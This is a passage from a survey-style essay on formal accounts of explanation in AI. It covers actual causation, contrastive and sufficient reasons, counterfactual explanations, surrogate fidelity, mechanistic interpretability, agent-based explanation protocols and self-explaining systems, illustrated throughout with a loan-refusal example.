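- AC3: No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The lack of a guarantor is an actual cause of the refusal, because adding one would have led to approval. The low income isn't an actual cause by itself, since the debt would still have led to a refusal, but the low income and the high debt together are. Halpern suggests thinking of such a set as a complete cause and each of its members as a cause.

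The clause in AC2 about holding other variables constant deals with backup causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so under a simple but-for test her throw isn't a cause. But if we hold constant that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without her throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

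### What the questioner already knows

A cause doesn't help somebody who already knows about it. Halpern and Pearl therefore defined explanation relative to the set of contexts that the explainee considers possible. Their original definition also had several conditions:

- The event happens in every context that the explainee considers possible.
- In each of those contexts where the proposed facts hold, they include an actual cause of the event.
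- The facts contain nothing unnecessary.
- The explainee doesn't already know whether the facts hold.

These conditions can rule out good explanations. Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match would be enough to start a forest fire, and that the explainee doesn't know beforehand whether either occurred. McAreavey and Liu show that the original definition then yields no explanation of the fire, because the explainee wasn't certain there would be a fire.

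Halpern later dropped the requirement of certainty. In the modified definition, the facts must be enough to bring about the event in every context the explainee considers possible, but they need to include only part of an actual cause.

Suppose a clerk knows that the applicant has no guarantor but hasn't seen the income or the debt. By the modified definition, "the income is below $40,000" explains the refusal to the clerk, because an applicant with a low income and no guarantor is refused whatever the debt. Someone who didn't know whether the applicant had a guarantor would need to hear both facts.

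Jan Borner thinks the modified definition still requires too much of the explainee. In one example, a fire can be started either by lightning or by a match dropped on spilled benzine. The explainee knows that lightning struck, and also that if somebody dropped a match, there must have been benzine on the ground. Under the modified definition, "somebody dropped a match" counts as an explanation, because the explainee could deduce the benzine. Borner objects that people don't work out everything that follows from what they know, so such explanations amount to riddles. Under Borner's definition, the explainer can leave out only what the explainee is already certain of, so the explanation must also mention the benzine.

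*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) adds a foil to this framework. It defines a contrastive cause as a pair of assignments of values to the same variables. The first assignment is at least part of an actual cause of the fact, and the second would be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation. Every variable must have a different value in each assignment, in line with Lipton's Difference Condition, and the pair must include as many variables as the other conditions allow.

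In Miller's example, a program identifies insects and spiders from a short table of features. Bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has four wings and a stinger while a fly has two wings and no stinger. The answer to "Why bee rather than fly?" should therefore cite the wings and the stinger. Changing only the number of wings would make the program output "unknown", because no creature in the table has two wings and a stinger. Miller proves that changing a full consistent set of the differences together would produce the foil, which is the alternative named in the question (here, "fly").

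Miller built his definition of contrastive explanation on Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation, and McAreavey and Liu show that it inherits the same faults. In the benzine case, it allows someone to explain why there was a fire rather than no fire by saying that nobody dropped a match. McAreavey and Liu rebuilt the definition using Halpern's modified conditions, and again using Borner's. They also proved that, when fact and foil can't both be true, all three versions pair part of an explanation of the fact with part of an explanation of the foil. The quality of a contrastive explanation is therefore limited by the definition of non-contrastive explanation it is built on.

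For the lender, Miller's definition of contrastive cause gives the guarantor, the income and the debt as three separate differences. Income and debt count separately because, when somebody gets a loan on those two alone, failing the requirement for either would have led to refusal. But an applicant who read this list might raise their income, leave their debt unchanged and be refused again.

### Reasons that come in sets

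Two definitions from research on classifiers treat such combinations as a unit. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines both for a model f and an input x. A set of features S is a sufficient reason if holding S at its values in x guarantees the same output whatever values the other features take, so that f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z. S is a contrastive reason if changing only the features in S could change the output, so that f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) for some z. Either kind of reason is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from being a reason of that kind.

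For the lender, a few trials are enough to find the contrastive reasons.

| Change to the application | Decision |
|---|---|
| Raise income to $40,000 | Refuse |
| Cut debt to $10,000 | Refuse |
| Raise income to $40,000 and cut debt to $10,000 | Approve |
| Add a guarantor | Approve |

The minimal contrastive reasons are {guarantor} and {income, debt}. These are also the actual causes of the refusal found earlier, because the inputs here don't affect one another.

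The refusal has two minimal sufficient reasons, {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, debt}. Having no guarantor and a low income guarantees refusal whatever the debt, and having no guarantor and a high debt guarantees it whatever the income. Lacking a guarantor isn't sufficient by itself, since the lender approves people without one if their income and debt are acceptable. Low income and high debt aren't sufficient even together, because a guarantor would outweigh them.

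The list of sufficient reasons determines the list of contrastive reasons, and vice versa. Every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If they shared none, one could change the output by changing the features in the contrastive reason while holding the sufficient reason constant, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient reason. Conversely, any set that includes at least one feature from every contrastive reason is sufficient, because holding those features constant prevents every change that would alter the output.

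Taking one feature from {guarantor} and one from {income, debt} therefore gives the minimal sufficient reasons, {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, debt}. In the same way, taking one feature from each sufficient reason gives back the original two sets. The guarantor appears in both reasons, so it is enough by itself, and the only other minimal choice is income from one and debt from the other.

A single score for each feature does not show this structure. Suppose we use SHAP to compare the applicant with a reference person who meets all three conditions. Removing the guarantor turns approval into refusal in four of the six orders in which the conditions can be removed. Removing the income condition does so in one order, and removing the debt condition does so in another, so the three features' shares of the refusal are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

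A stricter lender might require a guarantor and either an acceptable income or an acceptable debt. The same calculation gives the same scores, but the two lists of reasons are swapped.

| | Original lender | Stricter lender |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP shares for guarantor, income and debt | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Minimal changes that lead to approval | Guarantor; or income and debt | Guarantor and income; or guarantor and debt |
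| Minimal sufficient reasons for refusal | Guarantor and income; or guarantor and debt | Guarantor; or income and debt |

An applicant who finds a guarantor will get a loan from the original lender but not from the stricter one, and the scores don't show this difference. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar point about linear models, using the example of someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. This person would call it a spider only after learning that it had both eight legs and no wings. It is unclear whether the belief that it is a bee depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings or weakly on both.

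### Counterfactual explanations and their cost

Contrastive reasons are closely related to counterfactual explanations, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell introduced to explainable AI in 2018. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input x′, usually close to the original, for which the model gives a different output. An example is "You would have got the loan with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $10,000." Such an input can be found by running the model, without inspecting it. McAreavey and Liu cite surveys that found more than 350 papers on the method.

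There are usually many counterfactuals to choose from, and the choice depends on what "close" means. If we count changed features, adding a guarantor is closest, because it changes one feature instead of two. If we instead add up the dollar changes and count a guarantor as $10,000, raising income by $5,000 and cutting debt by $2,000 is closer. McAreavey and Liu complain that researchers often have little theoretical or empirical justification for the measure they choose. It would make sense to measure how hard each change is for the applicant, but the bank may have no way of knowing that.

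With three features, anyone can check every combination by hand, but the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Bassan and colleagues review results showing that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so no known method stays fast in every case as the trees grow. The problem is harder still for a neural network. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is fast for a decision tree but NP-hard for a neural network. So even for a model that people can read, it may be much easier to tell an applicant what to change than to find the smallest set of facts that guaranteed the refusal.

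Sufficient reasons can also be too long to be useful, because they have to hold for every possible value of the other features, however unlikely. Many researchers therefore accept a reason that makes the output likely enough, such as 95% probable. But adding a true fact to such a reason can make the explanation worse by lowering that probability. Suppose the original lender refuses somebody who earns $50,000, owes $12,000 and has no guarantor. Once we hold the lack of a guarantor constant, refusal is less likely if we also hold the income at $50,000 than if we let it vary. Partly because of this, even finding a reason from which no feature can be dropped becomes NP-hard for decision trees.

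Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem disappears for global explanations, which average over all the cases. Adding a feature never lowers this average probability, so a program can discard unnecessary features efficiently. With a fixed dataset, this works even for neural networks. But the result doesn't help a person who wants to know about one refusal. For local explanations like that, they show that even finding a set close to the smallest size is intractable.

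### Looking inside a network

Sufficient and contrastive reasons depend only on which inputs produce which outputs. One program might compute the lender's rule as "(income and debt) or guarantor" and another as "(income or guarantor) and (debt or guarantor)". Both give the same decision for every possible applicant, so they have the same reasons, even though their intermediate steps differ. Finding out which steps a program goes through requires examining its internal workings.

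Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore ask for more than fidelity, which they call behavioural faithfulness. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

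- Model-level: the explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the larger system that chooses words from its output or gives it tools.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network. A helpful idealisation is not enough.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives an unbroken chain of steps from input to output. A correlation, a purpose or a general law would not do.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could refute.

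Suppose a researcher reports that one unit in a lending network activates when income and debt are both acceptable, and passes its signal to the output. The researcher also finds that switching the unit off would make the network refuse everyone without a guarantor. With the remaining steps filled in, this explanation could meet all four conditions. The explanation "The network is trying to avoid bad loans" would not meet all four, because it cites a purpose instead of a chain of causes.

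Mechanistic explanation has a long history in the life sciences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as showing how the parts of a system, their activities and their organisation together produce the system's behaviour. Philosophers disagree about how much detail such an explanation needs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse included channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but not the molecular machinery that opens them. Carl Craver considers the model a mere sketch of a mechanism for that reason. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that more detail is always better, a view readers often attribute to him, and accepts that there are good practical reasons to leave details out.

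Neural networks are a useful test of this dispute because researchers already have all the detail. They know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly and can alter any part of the network. Yet, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers still don't understand how the network works. They lack a shorter description that keeps the steps that matter. This supports the philosophers who think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

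Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge limits to their definition. People mostly deal with whole AI systems, and an account of the network alone may explain little about a system that searches, calls tools or combines several models. They admit that restricting the field to the model level is a historical accident. Low-level explanations may also fail to answer higher-level questions, much as knowing the physics of particles doesn't tell us how a market works. The approach also depends on their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn. If it is false, a network may contain an explanation that nobody can use.

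Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept another limit, that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. This creates some tension with the ontic condition. An engineer who wants to guarantee a network's safety, for example, needs more precision than one who wants to steer it roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that the choice of method brings in assumptions. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and using them presupposes that the network represents things that way. This is all compatible with the ontic condition, because an explanation can leave out some details and still be accurate about the rest, but facts about the network alone can't determine which explanation is best.

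### Choosing between explanations

Researchers sometimes have to choose between explanations that both look valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi open a companion paper with such a case. Two teams, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, had studied how the same network performs an algorithmic task, and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, respond with a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give most of them a mathematical definition. The main ones are:

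- Accuracy: the probability of the observed data x given the explanation E, or P(x | E).
- Co-explanation: how much better E accounts for the observations jointly than one by one, or log[P(x | E) / ∏P(xᵢ | E)].
- Simplicity: few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation.
- Fruitfulness: success in predicting data that nobody had when they devised the explanation.
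- Being hard to vary: no small edit to E improves log P(x | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity. This penalises explanations that people can patch to fit any result.
- Lawfulness: an appeal to general principles about neural networks.

They then rate several methods. Sparse autoencoders do well on falsifiability, but researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary to improve the fit, and some features barely affect the network's behavior. Circuit analysis, which isolates the connected parts of a network responsible for a task, gives causal explanations. But researchers tend to study each circuit separately, so the results rarely unify anything or lead to general laws.

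Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, which test explanations produced by other methods. A researcher uses the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level. The better the explanation captures the mechanism, the shorter the proof and the tighter the guarantee should be. This is a demanding test, because a plausible explanation that doesn't match the network won't shorten the proof. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger networks.

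The list doesn't settle every choice between explanations. Accuracy often conflicts with simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the three measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. Lombrozo's experiments on diagnosis also suggest that simplicity may not be a sign of truth. Compact proofs offer better support for simplicity, because there a short explanation counts only if it proves something about the network.

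### One standard or several

Schuster and Boge take what they call a "strongly pluralist stance". They think that different types of explanation suit different purposes, and that one phenomenon can have several good explanations. For instance, we can explain a rainbow by deducing it from the laws of optics or by following sunlight through raindrops.

Some philosophers want a single standard. Michael Strevens argues that all explanation is causal in a broad sense. To explain an event, one starts with the physical influences on it and removes every detail that made no difference to whether it happened. Strevens also requires the remaining causes to be physically similar to one another. This is awkward for ecology, where researchers use the same equations for many kinds of predator and prey, from lions and zebras to spiders and flies. By his standard these explanations are shallow unless one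 fills in the physical details, yet the ecologists who use them seem satisfied. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want common definitions, so that researchers can compare explanations objectively, though they call their framework pluralist because it combines several traditions.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) go further than most pluralists in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*. They argue that XAI methods rest on different assumptions about whether explanations exist independently of people and whether we can know them, so comparing methods with different assumptions may be difficult or meaningless. They sort four closely related techniques for highlighting the important parts of an image into four different philosophical camps. They class one of these, Integrated Gradients, as "postmodern", partly because it explains an input only relative to a reference input.

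That classification seems strained. An explanation relative to a reference is contrastive, and once someone chooses the reference, there is a definite fact about how the output differs. The lender example better supports a more modest pluralism. An applicant who wants a loan needs the contrastive reasons, one who wants to challenge the grounds for refusal needs the sufficient reasons, and a developer may need the intermediate steps. All of these answers can be true of the same program. But the two teams that proposed incompatible mechanisms for one network were answering the same question, so at least one of them was wrong.

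Researchers usually have no correct explanation to check a method against, which Schuster and Boge call the ground-truth problem. They propose trusting an explanation more when several methods agree on it, provided that each method also gives consistent results when researchers vary how they apply it. But they accept that all the methods can agree and still be wrong. Agreement is also a poor test when the methods address different questions. For example, SHAP and a list of contrastive reasons describe the lender's refusal differently, but neither description is wrong.

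## Explaining as making a model easier for another agent to read

Researchers build surrogates because people can read them more easily than the models they imitate. In 2020 Ciatto and colleagues based a formal definition of explanation on this idea. They work on multi-agent systems, in which independent programs and people act and exchange messages, so either the explainer or the explainee in their framework can be a program.

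This account distinguishes interpreting from explaining. Interpreting an object means giving it a meaning, which depends on what the interpreter already knows. Explaining an object means producing another object from it that is easier to interpret. For example, extracting a small decision tree from a network is explaining, while working out what the tree implies for your own loan application is interpreting.

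### The definitions

Suppose a model M takes in loan applications and outputs decisions. The framework describes an explanation of M using these terms:

- Z is the set of inputs that the explanation covers, which is every possible input if the explanation is global.
- r is a "representation means", a way of presenting a model. It yields a representation R = r(M, Z), such as a diagram of the network or a plot of the boundary between approvals and refusals.
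- I_A(R) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily agent A can interpret R.
- E is an "explanation strategy", which turns M into another model for the same task, M′ = E(M, Z).

The new model M′ then has to meet two conditions. The first is fidelity: M′ must be δ-admissible on Z, meaning that Δf(M(Z), M′(Z)) < δ, where Δf measures how much the two models' outputs differ and δ is a small threshold. The second is that M′ must be ε-clear for A, meaning that it has some representation R′ for which I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε. In other words, A finds R′ easier to read than the original representation R by more than a set margin ε.

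Only the second test involves A. *An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues, 2020), a three-page version of the framework, therefore calls interpretation subjective and explanation objective. Anyone who runs the same strategy on the same model should get the same M′, regardless of who will read it. But whether M′ helps anybody is still subjective, and an explanation can make things clearer for the explainer but not for the explainee.

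An explainer can make a model easier to read by changing either the representation or the model itself. In practice it may have to change both, because each type of model has only a few natural representations. For example, a neural network can't be drawn directly as a series of yes-or-no choices, so an explainer that wants such a drawing has to build a decision tree first.

The clarity test is easier to pass than it looks. It only requires one representation of M′ to be clearer than one representation of M, and almost anything is clearer than a table of weights. Ciatto and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which every representation of M′ must be clearer than the clearest representation of M, but they leave open which version to use.

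### Four standard problems restated

To check that the framework covers existing work, Ciatto and colleagues used it to restate four problems from a survey by Riccardo Guidotti and others.

| Problem | What the explainer has to find | Example for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | A model M′ = E(M) that is admissible and clear over all inputs | A tree that imitates the whole network |
| Outcome explanation | A model M′ = E(M, Z) that is admissible and clear on a small set Z | LIME's weighted sum for applications similar to a refused one |
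| Model inspection | A new representation R′ = r′(M) with I_A(R′) > I_A(R) | A plot of how the average prediction changes with income |
| Transparent design | A model M, learned from data, with a representation R for which I_A(R) > 1 − δ | A list of rules that makes the decisions itself |

Model inspection gives a better picture of the original model without building a second one. Some other methods build a surrogate using only the black box's inputs and outputs, a strategy Ciatto and colleagues call "pedagogical." Such a method must also solve the transparent design problem, because it learns a readable model from data labeled by the black box.

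Some methods don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Plots of how predictions change with a feature appear in the paper as both a way to explain a model and a way to inspect one. They fit better under inspection because a plot depicts M but doesn't make decisions itself. A list of feature scores also has no outputs to compare with M's until someone turns the scores into a prediction, as LIME does by adding them up.

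Two of the definitions also don't require accuracy. Any picture that A finds easier to read solves the inspection problem, even if it leaves out what A wanted to know. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier responds to. The map offered as evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the map for a transverse flute. The husky map was easy to read but didn't explain why the classifier chose the dog. The definition of transparent design doesn't require good predictions, so a model that refuses everyone would satisfy it.

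### Where the tree and the network disagree

Ciatto and colleagues describe Δf as a difference in performance, without giving a formula. A difference in accuracy would be a poor choice. Two models can each be right about 90% of applicants and still disagree about 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. A better choice is the share of cases in which the outputs differ:

Δf = (number of cases in Z where M and M′ give different outputs) / (number of cases in Z)

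Suppose a bank explains its network with a small decision tree and compares the two on 100 loan applications. They disagree on four, including three of the ten borderline ones. The bank sets δ at 0.05.

| Set of cases | Cases | Disagreements | Δf | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 100 | 4 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Borderline applications | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | No |
| All the others | 90 | 1 | 0.01 | Yes |

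The bank can truthfully report that the tree matches the network 96% of the time, but for three of the ten borderline applicants, the tree gives reasons for a decision the network didn't make. These applicants may also have the most use for an explanation, since a small change could have altered their result. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) likewise stresses that a local surrogate's fidelity depends on the region where researchers evaluate it and on the altered inputs they used to fit it.

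Making Z smaller doesn't solve the problem. If Z contains one applicant, Δf can only be 0 or 1, so any model that gives the right output for that person is admissible. "Refuse everyone" would then be an admissible and extremely clear explanation of every refusal. It can be admissible even when Z contains all 100 applicants, because if the network refuses 97 of them, "refuse everyone" disagrees with it on only three.

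A fidelity figure is therefore hard to assess without knowing which cases it covers and how well a trivial model would do on them.

### Matching outputs without matching reasons

Rudin objects to surrogates because a model can reproduce another's outputs using different features, as the COMPAS case illustrated. Suppose the bank's network refuses people because of low income and never uses the savings account entry. In the bank's records, people with low incomes rarely have savings accounts, so a tree that refuses everyone without one could be admissible on those records. An applicant who read the tree might open an account, apply again and be surprised by a second refusal.

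*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when an open language model can help explain a closed one, separates three ways in which a surrogate can match its target:

- Prediction fidelity: the two models give similar outputs.
- Attribution fidelity: removing a given part of the input affects both models similarly.
- Mechanistic fidelity: the two models work in similar ways internally.

The first two require only the probabilities that each model assigns to its outputs, while the third requires access to the models' internals. The paper calls high prediction fidelity with low attribution fidelity "a critical failure mode". The bank's tree has this fault, and the bank could detect it by changing the savings entry on some applications and rerunning both models.

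Rudin's claim that a surrogate must sometimes be wrong isn't true of every surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that require the surrogate to match the original's output on every input in the domain of interest. But these methods arguably strengthen Rudin's practical case, because if the bank had a readable tree that always matched its network, it could use the tree to make the decisions.

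Exact agreement would also partly answer the objection about different features. If two models agree on every possible combination of inputs, then changing the savings entry alters one model's output exactly when it alters the other's. The models must therefore depend on the same entries, though they may reach their outputs by different steps. The objection applies to the bank's tree because its records contain so few people with low incomes and savings accounts. It would also apply to an "exact" surrogate if the domain of interest excluded such people.

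Experiments suggest that approximate surrogates do have this problem. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers used explanations of positive predictions to make predictions themselves. On three credit and loan datasets, LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 3.3%, 15.7% and 19.8%, meaning that some people fitted the explanation but did not get the positive prediction. The other methods in the comparison had no false positives.

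Another problem is that a linear surrogate can have high fidelity to a network and still miss whatever makes the network predict better than simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025) found this in *Faithful to What?*, using networks that predict quantities instead of making yes-or-no decisions. In several cases, the surrogate predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. In the bank's example, the network may be worth using because it judges borderline applicants better, and the tree fails to imitate it on those applicants in particular.

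*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that local explanations are tools with a limited purpose, and that researchers should validate them and state their limits instead of abandoning them. It adds that finding a flaw in a model's reasoning can teach scientists something. This is a good defence of surrogates in research, where people can run more tests, but it is weaker for explanations given to loan applicants, who usually receive only one and can't check it against the network.

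### Scores that only have an order

Ciatto and colleagues accept that nobody can observe I_A directly in most cases. They say this doesn't matter because they care only about the order of the scores, not their absolute values. But the definition of ε-clear uses the difference between two scores, which can't be calculated from their order alone.

Suppose a clerk's scores are 0.2 for a diagram of the network and 0.5 for a drawing of the tree. With ε set at 0.25, the tree is clear because the difference, 0.3, is greater than ε. Squaring both scores gives 0.04 and 0.25. The clerk still prefers the tree, but the difference is now 0.21, so the tree is no longer clear. If only the order of the scores matters, both pairs describe the same clerk, and the definition doesn't settle whether the tree is clear. The definition of transparent design has the same problem, because it compares a score with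 the fixed value 1 − δ. Ciatto and colleagues also let ε be "arbitrarily big", although two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

The simplest fix is to set ε to zero, so that an explanation is clear whenever A finds it easier than the original, but this loses the distinction between slightly clearer and much clearer. The alternative is to define the score by something measurable, such as the share of the model's decisions that A can predict after reading the representation. Differences in score would then be meaningful, but only for the task tested.

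A separate ordering of explanations for each person also doesn't allow comparisons between people. If the clerk prefers a tree and a loan officer prefers a plot, these orderings don't show which would help the two of them more overall. This is a problem when one explainer has to address a group.

### Asking again

Since an explanation that is clear to one agent may not be clear to another, Ciatto and colleagues propose that the two agents settle the matter by exchanging messages. They outline a request-and-response protocol:

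1. The explainee asks for an explanation, or the explainer offers one. It concerns how M behaves on some data X, which the explainee has seen in a representation R.
2. The explainer, who may have a larger dataset X′, replies with either a new representation of the same model, r′(M, X′), or a representation of a new model, r″(E(M), X′).
3. The explainee gives feedback on how well it understood the reply.
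4. If necessary, they go another round, either on one part of the explanation, perhaps in more detail, or on the whole of it.

The exchange could go on forever, so the protocol needs a way to stop. With one explainer and one explainee, if the explainer has already given its most detailed representation, it stops and reports that it has nothing to add, and the explanation has failed.

When one agent explains something to many others, they may understand the same explanation differently. Ciatto and colleagues suggest using defeasible reasoning, in which agents can withdraw a conclusion when they learn something that counts against it. When many agents explain to many others, the explainers might also need ways to support one another's explanations. The agents could form smaller groups, each with an explanation suited to it.

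These are suggestions for future work. Ciatto and colleagues didn't specify the messages or run any experiments. It is also unclear how defeasible reasoning would help a group whose members simply find different pictures easy to read.

*A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations* (Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues, 2023), which shares two of the earlier paper's four authors, specifies the one-to-one case for programs that make recommendations. It defines 13 types of message. Suppose a user asks where to eat and the program recommends an Asian restaurant. The user can accept the recommendation, reject it, ask why the program made it, or ask why the program didn't recommend a steakhouse. If the user asks why and finds the answer unclear, they can say so and get another. If the user asks about the steakhouse, the program either compares the two restaurants or explains why the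 steakhouse is unsuitable, for instance because steak conflicts with the user's diet. The user can still choose the steakhouse in either case.

The "unclear" message makes a hidden score unnecessary, because the program can wait for the user to complain. But the program has no message for saying that it has nothing more to add, so the stopping rule from the 2020 outline is missing. The team also released PyXMas, a software library that implements the protocol, but left its effects on users to future studies.

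### Adding to what the listener believes

Engineers working on self-explaining machines have developed a different scheme, in which the explainer doesn't build a second model. *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems* (Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler, 2022) proposed it for digitally controlled systems such as autonomous vehicles. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) presents it as a triple (M, B, T), where M is a model of how the system behaves, B is background belief about the situation, and T is the target to be explained.

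The explainer and the addressee each have their own model and beliefs. The addressee A needs an explanation when T doesn't follow from M_A and B_A. An explanation is a piece of information X that makes it follow:

M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means that the right side follows from the left. If X contradicts one of A's beliefs, X replaces that belief, and Dominik and Drechsler write ⊕ instead of +. They call this a counterfactual explanation, though it corrects a belief instead of describing a change to the input.

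The lender in the earlier example has a debt limit of $10,000 for people without a guarantor. An applicant who knows the lender's rule, earns enough and has no guarantor believes they owe $9,000, so they can't understand why the lender refused them. They forgot a store card and actually owe $12,000. Telling them this corrects B_A, and the refusal then follows from the rule.

This test doesn't need a score for how readable something is, but it shares some problems with Hempel's deductions from laws because it has the same form. Adding "the lender refused you" to the applicant's beliefs makes the refusal follow trivially. So does adding "the lender sent you a refusal letter", if the applicant believes that only refused people get one. Borner's complaint about riddles applies too, because under the formula, the addressee understands anything they could deduce. The test also keeps M_A fixed,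 so it doesn't cover an applicant who is wrong about the rule itself, which model reconciliation does.

Dominik and Drechsler avoid the trivial answers by restricting X. Their explanations come from a system's written specification, which lists scenarios in the form "given this situation, when this happens, then this results". X may contain only the "given" and "when" parts. In their example, a program crashes on a simulated processor when it tries to store a number at memory address 34. Under the relevant scenario, this instruction causes an error unless the address is divisible by four. The explanation cites the instruction and the address, and adds that address 24 worked because it is divisible by four.

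An explanation like this describes what the designers intended, so it is faithful only if the finished system follows the specification. Dominik and Drechsler accept that local explanations require the system and its specification to be close.

*On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Akbari and Drechsler, 2026) notes that the original 2022 proposal had no experimental evaluation. Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey have since built a working algorithm on similar ideas (*Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, 2026). In one of their cases, a wind park orders a turbine to run normally, but the turbine adjusts its blades instead. The algorithm combines the park's simple model of the turbine with the turbine's own detailed model and its assumptions about its surroundings. If these can't all be true while the turbine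 does what the park expects, the algorithm removes assumptions one at a time until they can. The removed assumptions are the explanation, which here is that the wind speed was above the limit.

The choice of which assumption to remove can matter. In a second case, a traffic controller tells a car to proceed, but the car brakes. The conflict involves both the fact that a pedestrian was in the way and the rule that cars stop for pedestrians, so removing either would resolve it. The algorithm removed the fact about the pedestrian, using weights that determine which assumptions to remove first. That is the better answer for a controller that already knows the rule, but a controller that didn't know it would also need the rule.

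The algorithm found correct explanations in every test, though the tests were simulations the researchers built. With up to ten cars, it took at most 0.6 seconds. For the turbine, the time rose from 0.22 seconds with 10 internal states to about 72 seconds with 31. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider this kind of calculation infeasible in real time and plan to store explanations for expected problems in advance.

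### Keeping a record of the evidence

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) separates interpreting from explaining, as Ciatto and colleagues do, but puts the boundary in a different place. Its General Framework for Generating Explanations borrows two terms from research on how organisations manage knowledge. "Sense-reading" is making sense of information one receives, and "sense-giving" is conveying a meaning to somebody else. An analyst reads evidence about a system and gives an account of it to a recipient, who reads that account in their own way.

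Ciatto and colleagues count fitting a decision tree to a neural network as explaining. Zhong says this only produces evidence, and that explaining begins when somebody selects from that evidence to answer a person's question. Zhong's use is closer to the everyday meaning, since an analyst who fits a tree but never shows it to anyone hasn't explained the network to anyone.

GFGE sorts the steps of an explanation method into five roles:

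- Data interpretation establishes what the inputs mean and which of them could change.
- Model interpretation reads off rules or mechanisms that the model itself uses.
- Output interpretation records what the model predicts.
- Post-hoc analysis does extra work, such as fitting a surrogate or searching for counterfactuals.
- Aggregation selects and words the findings for a particular question and audience, and may not add new claims.

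The roles distinguish explanations that look identical. The rule "Refuse if debt exceeds $10,000" comes from model interpretation if the bank's program uses it. If the rule comes from a surrogate tree, it is post-hoc analysis and may be wrong about the program. A language model that writes the final explanation may only put recorded findings into words, and any new reason it offers needs its own evidence first.

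Each claim carries a record of its source, the step that produced it, the earlier claims it relies on, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. For the bank's tree, the record might show that the rules come from a surrogate, that the bank compared the surrogate with the network on 100 applications, and that the two disagreed on three of the ten borderline applications. Ciatto and colleagues' framework would reduce this record to whether the tree is admissible on whichever set the bank chose.

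Zhong says that a complete record doesn't show that an explanation is faithful or that anyone understood it. The evidence for GFGE is also limited. Zhong applied it to many published methods and compared it with two other frameworks on three of them, but did all the sorting alone and didn't test GFGE on users. Other researchers might assign the same steps to different roles. Zhong proposes testing this by having at least two people independently sort methods they haven't seen.

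## Explaining an action by the agent's beliefs, goals and preferences

People usually explain what somebody did by citing what that person wanted and believed. Many researchers think robots should explain their actions in the same terms, and some have built programs that do. A nurse who asks why a delivery robot took the long corridor needs this kind of explanation, not a more readable copy of the robot's software.

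### How people explain actions

Most of this research starts from a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle, which Miller considers the most mature account of how people explain behaviour. According to Malle, people explain unintentional behaviour, such as tripping on a step, by its causes alone. They explain intentional actions in three ways:

- Reasons are the mental states in light of which somebody acted. For example, a nurse went to the pharmacy to get insulin for a patient.
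- Causal histories are background factors that led to those reasons, such as personality, culture or mood. The nurse may be a conscientious person.
- Enabling factors explain how somebody managed to do what they intended. The nurse got into the pharmacy with a key card.

Knobe and Malle illustrate the difference between reasons and causal histories with Jessie, who punishes a son for breaking a window. The broken window is Jessie's reason. If Jessie is a tyrant, that may also have led to the punishment, but it is causal history rather than a reason, because nobody thinks "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son". Causal histories can make people look less rational, because they don't show what the person saw in favour of the action.

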